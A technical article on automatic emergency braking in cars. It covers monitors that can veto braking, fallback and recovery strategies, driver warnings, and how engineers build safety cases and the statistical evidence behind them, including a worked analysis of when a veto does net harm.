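A veto leaves the car without automatic braking for that object. If the pedestrian 30 m ahead is real, a driver who starts braking 0.8 s after the veto hits them at about 12 m/s, and one who takes 1.3 s hits them at 18 m/s. The driver can stop in time only if they were already reacting when the veto began.

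The system can switch to a simpler channel, such as radar or lidar with geometric rules, without requiring the driver to act. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, the planned response to an unfamiliar object is to switch to rule-based lidar, and the last resort is a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that one sensing or timing failure can cause both the monitor and the fallback to fail. The corridor monitor reduces this risk by running on its own computer and exchanging only the planned path, warnings and brake requests with the main system.

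Warnings avoid needless braking, but drivers often ignore them. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, reports that about half of the forward collision alarms in studies of everyday driving were unnecessary and drew little or no response. An unfamiliar sound can also delay drivers' responses. Robinson, Lerner and colleagues (2011), in *Crash Warning Interface Metrics*, had people use one collision alert over two simulator sessions, then told them they were driving a different car. Drivers who switched from an alert designed for trucks to one designed for cars braked much later than before. The researchers suspect that these drivers mistook the new alert for a ringing phone. Switching in the other direction had no significant effect.

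Gentle braking mainly protects the car behind. The research vehicle in *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) slows at 1 m/s² when an essential component reports an error, with a safety operator on board. If a driver behind takes 1.5 s to react, the gap shrinks by only about 1.1 m in that time. But a car braking this gently from 20 m/s would hit a pedestrian 30 m ahead at 18 m/s. The policy suits a fault on a clear road, where the operator has time to take over.

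### How the right response depends on the driver

Hard braking is justified when the probability that a detected pedestrian is real exceeds the earlier threshold, C/(B + C), where B is the harm that braking prevents and C is the harm of braking for nothing. B depends on what the driver would do without automatic braking. Suppose 80% of the monitor's alarms are correct, so 20% of the detections it flags are real pedestrians. If B is ten times C, as before, the threshold is 9% and a veto is a mistake. If an attentive driver would prevent nine-tenths of that harm anyway, B falls to the same size as C, the threshold rises to 50%, and the veto is the better choice.

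If the driver is attentive, cancelling automatic braking after an alarm is easiest to justify early. When a pedestrian is 4 s away, the driver can still stop and the system can collect more images. At 1.5 s, even a good driver can do little more than reduce the impact speed, so the software should require much stronger evidence before cancelling braking.

Partial automation weakens the case for relying on the driver, whatever the distance to the hazard. Paula and colleagues concluded in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they must recognise a malfunction themselves. They recommend that the car warn of a possible malfunction before it enters a bend, or at the latest 1.74 s before the driver must steer. This was the upper limit of the steering reaction times they found. Most of the accident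 analysts they surveyed expected drivers to need extra time to understand a warning before reacting to it.

A continuous display can help drivers when the system raises no alarm. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator with partial automation that failed without warning. Some drivers saw boxes projected around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. In a failure, the box around the hazard was missing or the planned path ran into it. The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, and this awareness appeared to explain much of why the displays helped drivers take over. Showing the planned path did more for trust, but more trust may not help when the car is about to hit something. The drivers were 23 to 42 years old and knew driver assistance well,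 so the results may not apply to older or less experienced drivers.

In a driverless vehicle, emergency braking is the fallback for the learned driving system, and nobody on board can correct a wrong veto. *AutoAgent0* first looks for a recovery manoeuvre that passes its safety check. If it finds none, it brakes conservatively without requiring the braking to pass that check. This is sensible when every alternative has failed, but engineers cannot claim the same assurance for the braking as for a checked manoeuvre.

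The fallback must also be able to handle the danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated runs in which its protected vehicle still failed. In all 30, the monitor had activated the fallback, but the fallback was insufficient. In 24 of them, the vehicle violated its safety requirements, and better detection alone would not have prevented this. In the Tempe crash, the software also detected the danger but relied on an operator who was not watching the road.

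### How long a veto lasts

A veto can apply to one image, to one object or to the rest of the journey. Each choice makes a different mistake more serious.

If a veto lasts for one image, the monitor checks the object again 0.1 s later. A mistaken veto then delays braking by only 0.1 s, or 2 m of travel at 20 m/s, provided the next check is right. But a false detection that persists across many images could trigger braking at any of them. If the monitor catches it with 99% probability in each of 30 images, and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Requiring the monitor to accept several images in a row before braking reduces this risk but adds the delays calculated earlier.

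If a veto lasts as long as the software tracks the object, the car can dismiss a shadow once and drive past it. But if the object is a real pedestrian, a mistaken veto at 60 m can last until impact. The software should cancel the veto when new evidence arrives, such as a radar echo from the same place. This kind of veto also depends on reliable tracking. If the tracker loses the object and then gives it a new identity, the veto ends by accident. If the tracker merges a shadow with a pedestrian walking past, the veto can transfer to the pedestrian.

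A veto for the whole journey makes sense only for a lasting fault, such as a cracked camera lens. It amounts to switching automatic emergency braking off, so the driver needs to know about it.

### Returning to normal operation

If the same threshold starts and ends an alarm, a score that fluctuates around it can switch the system back and forth several times a second. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for ending an alarm than for starting one. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when the image error exceeds 0.03 and end it only after the error has stayed below 0.02 for one second.

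Researchers at first paid little attention to how the complex controller regains control after an alarm. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the original Simplex design had no way to do this. Later researchers suggested a stricter condition for returning control to the complex controller than for taking it away. One version switches back only if the system will be safe for the next two time steps whichever controller is in charge. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before switching back.

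Two robots use such conditions. The drone in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) treats its vision as lost when the last accepted update is more than 0.15 s old. It treats vision as restored only after vision recovers and it accepts three more updates. The drone also slows almost to a halt for half a second, then takes at least 3 s to rejoin its route. The ground robot in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) pauses for 0.6 s after recovering and applies a more lenient threshold for the next 0.8 s. Without this grace period, it kept falling back into recovery.

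Carmakers can't use these numbers directly. At 20 m/s, a car that uses a lenient threshold for 0.8 s travels 16 m with a less sensitive monitor. The right waiting time depends on the fallback. Waiting several extra seconds does little harm if radar can still brake the car, but it leaves the car unprotected for that time if the fallback is no automatic braking.

Some faults need a person to confirm that they are over. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, a remote operator can take responsibility for a vehicle and must confirm the return to normal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends resuming only after the original problem is gone, and limiting repeated automatic attempts. According to Nissan's manual for the 2025 Leaf, after dirt blocks the radar, the driver must stop, clean the cover and restart the car. If the collision warning is interrupted on a long bridge or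 in a desert, where few structures reflect the radar, it resumes by itself when the surroundings change.

### Always keeping a safe way out

A fallback works only if the car is still in a position to carry it out when the monitor raises an alarm. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore plan the fallback before anything goes wrong. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again.

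Their central idea is a recovery set, a set of safe states in which the vehicle can stay without its learned perception. Let x be the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and let y be the measurements that remain reliable when the camera fails. A simple rule π chooses the controls from y alone, w is a disturbance such as wind, and f gives the next state. R is a recovery set if

f(x, π(y), w) is in R for every x in R and every allowed w.

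An aircraft stopped on a taxi route meets this condition if it keeps its brakes on. A car parked on a wide hard shoulder roughly meets it too, but a car stopped in a motorway lane may not, because other traffic can hit it.

At every time step, the controller does the following:

1. It takes the camera's estimate of the state and a fixed limit on the normal error, which together give a range of possible true states.
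2. It calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback uses only the reliable measurements and must reach the recovery set from every state in the range.
3. It makes both plans start with the same action and carries out that action.
4. If the monitor then raises an alarm, it follows the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise, it plans again.

The safety proof requires the monitor to raise an alarm no later than the first time the perception error exceeds the limit. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on recorded runs, using only the first such moment in each run. This avoids treating consecutive, nearly identical images as independent evidence. If n runs contain a fault, the probability of missing a fault in a new run is at most

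δ + 1/(n + 1),

where δ is a tolerance that the engineers choose. With 49 faults and δ set to 8%, the limit is 10%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 1,000 recorded faults. The limit also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, and it becomes weaker when the weather or the controller's behaviour changes.

### What the simulations showed

In the first simulation, a drone lost its vision while landing. Its controller abandoned the landing and flew away, while one that assumed perception would always work crashed. In the second, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It kept a landing place available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan to reach the far side. A drone that started looking for a landing place only after its vision failed came down in the road. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead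 but not how well the whole system works.

In the third simulation, which included a real monitor, an aircraft taxied along a runway and had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. Its perception network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated an autoencoder monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With a tolerance of 10% for missed faults, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the stops prevented a failure, and the rest were needless.

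The researchers blame the needless stops on their imperfect measure of unfamiliar images. The definition of a fault probably contributed too. The monitor very rarely raised an alarm in a run without a perception fault, but any error of more than 1.3 m or 7° counted as a fault. An aircraft can misjudge its position by 1.5 m and still stay on a runway that allows 6 m of deviation. A looser definition would reduce needless stops but force the aircraft to move more cautiously all the time.

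The method also has no way to return to normal operation after a fault. This matters little for a single taxiing test, but a car that stopped for every patch of spray and stayed there would be unusable. The controller also keeps a recovery set within reach by adjusting the vehicle's speed and path before any alarm, whereas AEB in a car with a human driver controls neither until an emergency. Recovery sets therefore suit driverless vehicles much better.

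### Later work on fallback plans

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, add a way to resume normal operation after an alarm. A fast check compares the current scene with earlier experience 20 times a second. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model determines whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the controller keeps it possible to continue as planned or switch to any of several fallback plans. An unusual but harmless object therefore causes some caution instead of a permanent stop.

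The slower model must answer within a time limit that engineers set in advance. If that limit were 2 s, a car at 20 m/s would travel up to 40 m while waiting, and it would have to keep every possible response available over that distance. A pedestrian 30 m ahead is too close for the car to wait. Consulting the slower model is more useful for deciding where to go after the first emergency response, or for interpreting strange scenes far ahead.

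Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, run more of the slow computation before any alarm. During normal operation, one model searches images for possible destinations, such as an empty roof for a drone or a vacant road shoulder for a car, and stores their positions. Another lists likely dangers, such as being near people. After an alarm, the vehicle plans a path to a stored destination, avoiding places that resemble those dangers.

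The accuracy of the danger check depended heavily on which model compared the descriptions. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe scenes was 90% with the best model and 66% with the worst. Slower reasoning models, when asked directly, scored 64% to 87%. A stored destination can become unsafe if another vehicle occupies it, so the car still has to check for obstacles on the way.

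### Dirty sensors, rain and low sun

A dirty camera or heavy rain can affect a car for the rest of a journey, so there is time to tell the driver. The effect on braking is hard to predict from the sensor's apparent condition. In track tests for AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a dirty windscreen caused no collisions at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h), but simulated rain led to collisions in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph.

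Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, covered the radars of three production cars with materials that imitated road grime, plant debris and poor repairs. The cars approached a stationary dummy vehicle at 25 mph with their cameras clear. One car lost its collision warning and its AEB under several of the coverings, while the other two braked as usual. This is good evidence that designs differ, but a test at 25 mph could easily miss a loss of radar range that would matter at 60 mph.

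Several manufacturers told researchers that they switch a system off when its self-check finds degraded performance, because the driver remains responsible. This removes the risk of needless braking caused by a bad sensor, but it can also remove help the driver could still use. In the Nissan Leaf, a blocked radar turns off both emergency braking and the collision warning, although a false warning would do far less harm than false braking.

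Switching off also requires the car to detect the problem. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based partial automation. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect conditions such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an updated check for poor visibility might have affected three of the nine. AEB that relies on the same kind of camera also has to detect glare.

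### Whether drivers understand the warnings

Regulations require a warning light when AEB is unavailable, but the light helps only if the driver notices and understands it. In an older car described on Volvo's *Collision warning* page, the message that pedestrian and cyclist braking is off appears when the engine starts and disappears after about 5 s, so a driver who is fastening a seat belt may miss it.

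Robinson and colleagues showed people photographs of car interiors and asked which crash warning systems were present and working. More than 40% of their answers about whether a system was present were wrong, yet they were confident in them. Reading extracts from an owner's manual helped only slightly. The participants did not know these systems beforehand, and the study dates from 2011, so today's drivers may do better.

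More recent surveys give limited grounds for optimism. Safe Driving for Life's *Why its important to look after your vehicle's sensors* (2024) reports a UK survey by the carmaker JLR in which 41% of respondents did not know what their assistance systems do or where the sensors are, and 36% had experienced sensor faults caused by dirt. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International adds that nearly 20% were unaware that dirt or ice can weaken emergency braking. *Warning signs* (Awan, 2025) describes another survey, in which nearly half of UK drivers did not understand basic warning lights for driver assistance. A car warranty company, which had an interest in a worrying result, commissioned that survey.

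Drivers seem much more likely to understand a warning light if they are familiar with it. In *Comprehensibility and impact of vehicle dashboard indicator light symbols*, a study of about 2,500 people, 60% of those who were familiar with the traction-control light understood it, compared with 2.5% of the others. For the ordinary brake warning light, the figures were 80% and 11%. The study did not test an AEB light, but many drivers rarely see one, so they are likely to find it unfamiliar when it comes on.

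A driver who understands the light must still leave a longer gap, slow down in the dark or clean the sensor, and these surveys and photograph tests did not measure whether people do so. A more specific message would probably help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends explicit limits on what the system can do in any reduced mode. If the radar is working but the camera is not, that could mean telling the driver that the car will still brake for vehicles but not for pedestrians.

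## How engineers argue that the measures are enough

A carmaker that has limited the braking, added a monitor and planned a fallback still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets out its reasons in a safety case. A safety case covers only a stated use, so one made for dry roads in daylight does not apply to the same car at night.

Engineers start from a claim, for example that the car brakes hard without cause less than once in a million kilometres. They split the claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keep splitting until a test, a calculation or a proof supports each one directly. They also write down their assumptions, such as that the radar is clean or the driver is attentive. If an assumption is false, the claim can be false even when every test result is correct.

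Safety cases used to be long prose reports, which readers often interpreted in different ways. Tim Kelly of the University of York introduced Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a tree. Claims, called goals, branch downwards into sub-goals. Other shapes mark the strategy behind each split, its context and assumptions, and the evidence at the ends of the branches. GSN makes an argument easier to follow, but *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) points out that it does not make the argument any better. The tree can still rest on weak evidence or leave out a necessary branch.

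### A safety case for a small test car

Ramakrishna and colleagues wrote a method for building such trees largely by software and tried it on two remote-control cars on an indoor track. The follower has automatic emergency braking and must not hit the leader. The top claim is that whenever the follower detects the leader, the distance between them stays above a safe minimum. (The paper's formula has the inequality the wrong way round, though the text makes the meaning clear.)

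The method first separates two situations, one with the leader stopped and one with it moving. In both, the follower must detect the leader, measure the distance and command the brakes. The method treats each of these tasks as a sub-claim and looks for supporting tests in a table of evidence. If no test supports a sub-claim directly, the method splits it into the components it depends on, such as the lidar for distance and the camera for detection, and searches again. If a component has no evidence, the search stops, because nobody can yet argue the claim. For the small car, the method had found evidence for every branch by the sixth round.

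| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions include |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar measures distances up to 12 m | Hardware and software tests | The leader is in range and the scanning motor works |
| The camera captures the leader at 0.1 to 1 m | Hardware and software tests | There is enough light |
| The learned detector finds the leader at 0.1 to 1 m | Software tests | The camera supplies an image and the model's weights are correct |
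| The braking software sends the command to brake | Software tests | The track surface allows braking |

The assumption in the third row leaves out most of the problem. A neural network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and no specification defines which numbers are correct. A safety case for a real car would have to replace that assumption with measured error rates. The table also covers each component separately and includes no test of whether the follower stops in time.

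Ramakrishna and colleagues also give the finished argument a confidence score. An expert rates the evidence from 0 to 1, giving the lidar 0.8 at up to 3 m and 0.5 beyond 6 m, and rating code in C++ above code in Python. A goal gets the lowest score among its sub-goals if it needs all of them, and the highest if one is enough.

These scores can help identify weak evidence, but they are not probabilities of safety. If three independent sub-claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 51%, but the method would give a score of 0.8. The method also treats the two driving situations as alternatives, so the final score is that of the better-supported one, even though the car has to be safe in both.

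### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. It has six stages, and each one ends with its own piece of the argument in GSN:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide what the vehicle needs from the model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the model must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 m away.
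2. **Requirements.** They turn that need into something they can measure in the model's output. Each box around a pedestrian might have to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.
3. **Data.** They specify which images the model needs, collect them and check them, with separate sets for training, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, justify their choices and check the result on the internal test set.
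5. **Verification.** Working independently of the model's development, they test it on the verification set, prove properties of it, or both.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the vehicle, list the errors they expect from it, arrange for the vehicle to tolerate them, and test the whole system.

If something fails at one stage, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one. The process also takes a lot of paperwork. When Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, they counted 34 pieces of evidence.

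The measures around the detector enter the argument at the first and last stages. In scoping, engineers may demand less of the model if a component without machine learning, such as a radar check, can also do the job. In deployment, they can make up for the model's known errors. For example, Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be right in 80% of images, in a car that acts on the majority result from several images. If errors were independent, the majority of five images would be right 94% of the time, but a detector's errors tend to occur in several images in a row.

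AMLAS does not cover some of the hardest claims. It takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, and it does not develop the argument that the test conditions resemble real use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS has few software tools, concentrates on development and does not fully explain how its arguments fit into the case for a whole vehicle. The criticism about development is only partly fair, because stage 6 requires checks on key assumptions while the vehicle is in use, and engineers must repeat that stage for every update.

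### What a veto gains and what it costs

A safety case for a monitor that can veto braking has to show that the veto prevents more harm than it causes. Let F be the rate of false detections that would cause hard braking, and E the rate of real emergencies. The detector misses a share m of the emergencies. The monitor vetoes a share d of the false detections and a share v of the true ones. Then:

ghost braking = F(1 − d)

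missed emergencies = E[m + (1 − m)v]

The second formula has one part for emergencies that the detector misses and another for emergencies that it detects but in which the monitor blocks the braking.

With invented values of F = 10 and E = 2 per million kilometres, d = 0.93, m = 0.002 and v = 0.03, the veto cuts ghost braking from 10 events to 0.7. It also raises missed emergencies from 0.004 to 0.064, a sixteenfold increase. Because the veto prevents 9.3 ghost braking events and adds about 0.06 missed emergencies, it does net harm only if a missed emergency is more than about 155 times as harmful as a ghost braking event.

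In general, the break-even ratio is Fd / [E(1 − m)v]. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Ghost brakings prevented | Emergencies newly missed | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers above | 9.3 | 0.06 | 155 |
| Monitor vetoes 10% of true detections (v = 0.1) | 9.3 | 0.20 | 47 |
| Better detector (F = 1) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 16 |
| Very good detector (F = 0.02) | 0.019 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

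A veto helps less as the detector improves, because there are fewer false detections to block but just as many real ones to block by mistake. The last row is plausible. When Wang and colleagues at Li Auto reviewed their model's decisions over its first 10 million km, justified braking decisions outnumbered false ones by more than 100 to 1. With two emergencies per million kilometres, that ratio implies at most about 0.02 false detections per million kilometres. At that rate, this monitor would do net harm unless ghost braking were more than three times as harmful as a missed emergency. A carmaker that improves its detector and keeps the old monitor could therefore make the car more dangerous.

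The averages also don't show who loses protection, so a safety case should give v separately for people the monitor is likely to flag as unfamiliar, such as wheelchair users.

### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss 1 hazard in 100, and either can brake the car. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard in 1 of 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01).

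Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, that makes both fail at once. These shared failures occur in 0.001 of cases. The remaining failures, 0.009 for each channel, coincide by chance in 0.009² = 0.000081 of cases. Both channels therefore fail together in 0.00108 of cases, or about 1 in 900, which is about eleven times the rate if all failures were independent.

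Adding a third channel with the same weakness to spray improves the result only to about 1 in 1,000. Halving every channel's failure rate improves it to about 1 in 1,900. Keeping the original two channels but reducing the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth gives about 1 in 5,000. So engineers gain most by finding what the channels share, which may be a power supply, a patch of windscreen, a set of training images or a mistaken requirement.

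Engineers need far less testing if they can assume that two channels fail independently. To support a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 directly, they would need about 30,000 test hazards with no joint miss. To support a rate of 1 in 100 for each channel, they need only about 300 hazards per channel, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, permits this kind of saving. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that it is valid only if engineers have shown that the channels share no cause of failure or have accounted for the dependence in their statistics. They add that a second, fully independent channel for all of AEB is usually too expensive, so in most cases the saving applies only to parts of the system.

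### What a distance without incidents can show

If events happen at random at a rate r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in N kilometres is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A test of N kilometres without an event therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a rate below about

3 / N.

The car must drive about 4.3 million km without a ghost braking to support the rate of 0.7 per million km in the veto example, and 47 million km without a missed emergency to support the rate of 0.064 per million km.

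The 95% figure means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a system that passes is 95% likely to be safe. Even a system that exactly meets the limit will fail 95% of the time, and a system must be about 28 times better than the limit to have a 90% chance of passing.

If an event occurs, engineers may not keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because that gives a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. They can decide in advance to tolerate one event, but the required distance then rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r. The worked example in ISO 21448 uses a confidence level of only 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues. Raising it to 95% makes the test 2.7 times as long.

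ISO 21448 derives its limit for ghost braking from human driving. In its example, AEB may brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is strict in one respect, because most ghost brakings do not cause a collision, and engineers may allow for that. If the limit is one collision per 10 million km and one ghost braking in ten causes a collision, the car may brake without reason once per million km. The test distance then falls from 30 million km to 3 million km. The shorter test is justified only if there is good evidence for the one-in-ten figure, which depends on traffic and on how hard the car brakes.

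Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. To show that they match human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

Prior evidence can shorten or lengthen a road test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, start from how confident engineers already are that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. If they are 90% confident, 69 million miles are enough, but if they are only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million. The paper suggests that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, which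 is a good argument for keeping the measures around a detector simple. But the difference of more than 400 million miles comes entirely from the starting belief, so a company that is optimistic about its own design could skip most of the test.

### What an update does to the evidence

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. This is strictly true, because even a small change to a network can alter its behaviour unexpectedly. A carmaker that updates its software every two months could therefore never complete a year-long test on a single version.

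Companies record sensor data on test drives and replay it through each new version of the software. Betschinske and colleagues accept this as a substitute for new driving if nothing but the software has changed and engineers have validated the replay. Replay cannot replace new driving after a change to the camera or its mounting position, because the recordings no longer match the data the car would receive.

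Engineers also argue that retraining the detector should not change the car's overall safety much, because the simple safety layer stays the same. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation. A retrained detector makes different mistakes, and the safety layer may catch fewer of them.

### Simulation, track tests, shadow mode and proof

Because road testing alone takes so long, engineers combine it with other methods, which have different blind spots.

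| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The result of a chosen failure, repeated thousands of times without danger | Whether real sensors and people behave like the simulated ones |
| Track test | Whether the real car stops in a staged emergency | How the car performs in the variety of real traffic |
| Shadow mode | How often the system would brake needlessly in real traffic | Emergencies it never noticed, and the effects of its braking |
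| Formal proof | That a property holds in every case the mathematical model covers | Whether the model matches the car and the road |

Simulation is best for working out the consequences of a detector's misses. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how researchers blocked the detector's output for several consecutive images while a simulated car approached a hazard. They tried five lengths of gap, with 100 runs each, which took 7.5 hours in total on one desktop computer. A test like this shows how many images in a row the detector can miss without the car crashing, but not how often a real detector would miss that many, because simulated images lack much of the dirt, glare and sensor noise that cause misses.

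Simulated traffic also has limits. In Li Auto's simulator, the car follows a recorded drive until the model brakes, and the software then calculates how the car slows. Other road users still move as recorded. The simulator can therefore estimate whether the car would have hit a pedestrian, but not whether an alert driver behind would have stopped in time.

Track tests use the real sensors, brakes and tyres, and engineers can stage an emergency that a driver might not meet in a lifetime. But the scene is much simpler than a street, and the tests are expensive to set up and hard to repeat in identical weather. If a car stops for a dummy in all twenty runs, the 3/N rule only supports the claim that its failure rate is below about 15% for that dummy in those track conditions.

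In shadow mode, the new system runs in a real car and records when it would have braked, but it has no control over the brakes, so its mistakes put nobody at risk. Li Auto ran its model this way for the first 10 million km. Specialists reviewed every decision to brake and checked each judgement a second time, which gave the company its ratio of 100 to 1. This is strong evidence about ghost braking because the car passes real shadows, signs and parked vehicles as often as they occur in normal driving.

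Shadow mode provides much weaker evidence about missed emergencies. The reviewers looked only at moments when the model would have braked, so the ratio left out any emergencies it missed. Engineers could find some of these by searching the recordings for crashes and hard braking by the driver. Shadow mode also cannot show how drivers would react to the braking or whether it would have prevented a crash.

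A company has to let the system brake to learn whether it reduces accidents. Li Auto did this, counted accidents from customers' reports and impact sensors, and reported a 35% gain in distance driven per accident. It did not publish the number of accidents, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. They also cannot tell minor scrapes from serious collisions.

Formal proof gives certainty about a mathematical description of the system. It works well for simple rules, such as the lidar check in *Perception Simplex*, and for some small networks. Hawkins and colleagues mention an aircraft collision-avoidance network for which a solver showed that the advice was consistent. Formal proof is much harder to apply to a camera network. Bensalem and colleagues explain that current methods can handle only a limited number of neurons or let only a limited number of inputs vary, while modern networks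 have millions or billions of neurons.

The properties that researchers can prove about images are also often irrelevant to safety. They may prove that the network gives the same answer for one photograph if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. As Hawkins and colleagues note, this is little evidence of how the network will handle the same scene in rain, which changes nearly all the pixels by a lot. Researchers also can't prove that the detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "pedestrian".

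Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways to reduce the distance that cars must drive to test AEB, including simulation and tests of selected scenarios. They found gaps in the justification or practical guidance for each and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. This conclusion is more credible because the work was funded by Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems that would benefit from shorter tests.

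### Bias in favour of the product

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to sell the car. They know the conclusion before they begin, so it is natural for them to look for supporting evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about advanced AI models in general, calls building a safety case an example of motivated reasoning.

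To counter bias in a safety argument, engineers can add a negative case, in which people search systematically for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the argument. For a claim that the car brakes for pedestrians, one defeater might be that the test images contained almost no children. The search can suffer from the same bias as the original argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) observes that engineers have no structured way to find defeaters, so the result depends on the reviewers' expertise and can be superficial. The paper sorts known defeaters into types, which gives reviewers a starting point.

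*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each doubt, or "defeater", with the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and its possible effect. The record is most useful when engineers dismiss a doubt, because an outsider can then check why. The paper also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make an argument look more thoroughly tested than it is, and of confidence figures that give an illusion of rigour. The warning about figures could also apply to the expert scores for the small test car. Written records make bias easier to detect, but only if someone with no stake in the product reads them and can delay the sale.

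### Assumptions that nobody has tested

A safety case can also depend too heavily on its assumptions, even when they are stated openly. Salvi and colleagues built a safety case around their stopped-car scenario, and one of its sub-goals, which they assumed was met, is that the analysis covers every hazardous way of failing to detect the car. That assumption is reasonable for a demonstration, but in a production car this sub-goal would be among the hardest to support, and the numbers elsewhere in the argument would mean little without it.

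An ODD monitor can check some assumptions while the car is driving, such as whether it is still daylight, but no sensor can check whether two channels fail independently or whether the test routes resembled the customers' roads. For assumptions like these, the best engineers can do is calculate how wrong they could be before the claim fails. The margin is very small in the camera and radar example, where the system would miss a target of 1 in 5,000 once shared causes accounted for just over 1% of each channel's failures.

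### Situations nobody thought of

Even a long road test can leave many unusual situations undiscovered. Suppose there are 100 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs on average once in 10 million km. A test of 10 million km has a 37% chance of missing any given kind, so about 37 of the 100 will appear for the first time after the car is on sale. Doubling the distance still leaves about 14. Once hundreds of thousands of customers are driving the car, they will encounter every kind many times a year.

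Statistical methods can estimate how many kinds of event a test has missed. If new kinds keep turning up late in the test, many more probably remain unseen. Engineers can also study near misses, which are far more common than failures. For ghost braking, they would measure how close the system came to braking needlessly on each drive, fit a curve to the most extreme values and extend it to the point where the car would have braked. Betschinske and colleagues regard this approach as promising, and in similar studies it needed much less driving than the 3/N rule. But its estimates depend heavily on how engineers define "close", and the curve will not reflect a kind of failure that gives no warning signs.

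The other reply is to keep reviewing the safety case after the car goes on sale. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor cars in use and check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends using weaknesses found in operation to write new requirements for the model. Monitoring works better for ghost braking than for missed emergencies. Drivers will probably complain if the car brakes hard on an empty road, but if they stop just in time for a pedestrian, they may never know that the car had failed to react.

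## SMIRK: a pedestrian braking system with a published safety case

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian braking system, because researchers had no openly available driver-assistance system with a complete safety case to study. It came out of a two-year project by the research institute RISE and several Swedish engineering companies. The detector dates from 2022 and is now old, but few systems are as open. Anyone can download the program, the 185 GB of labelled images and the test reports. In *SMIRK*, a companion paper about the software, Socha, Borg and Henriksson offer the system for research on testing, requirements and verification.

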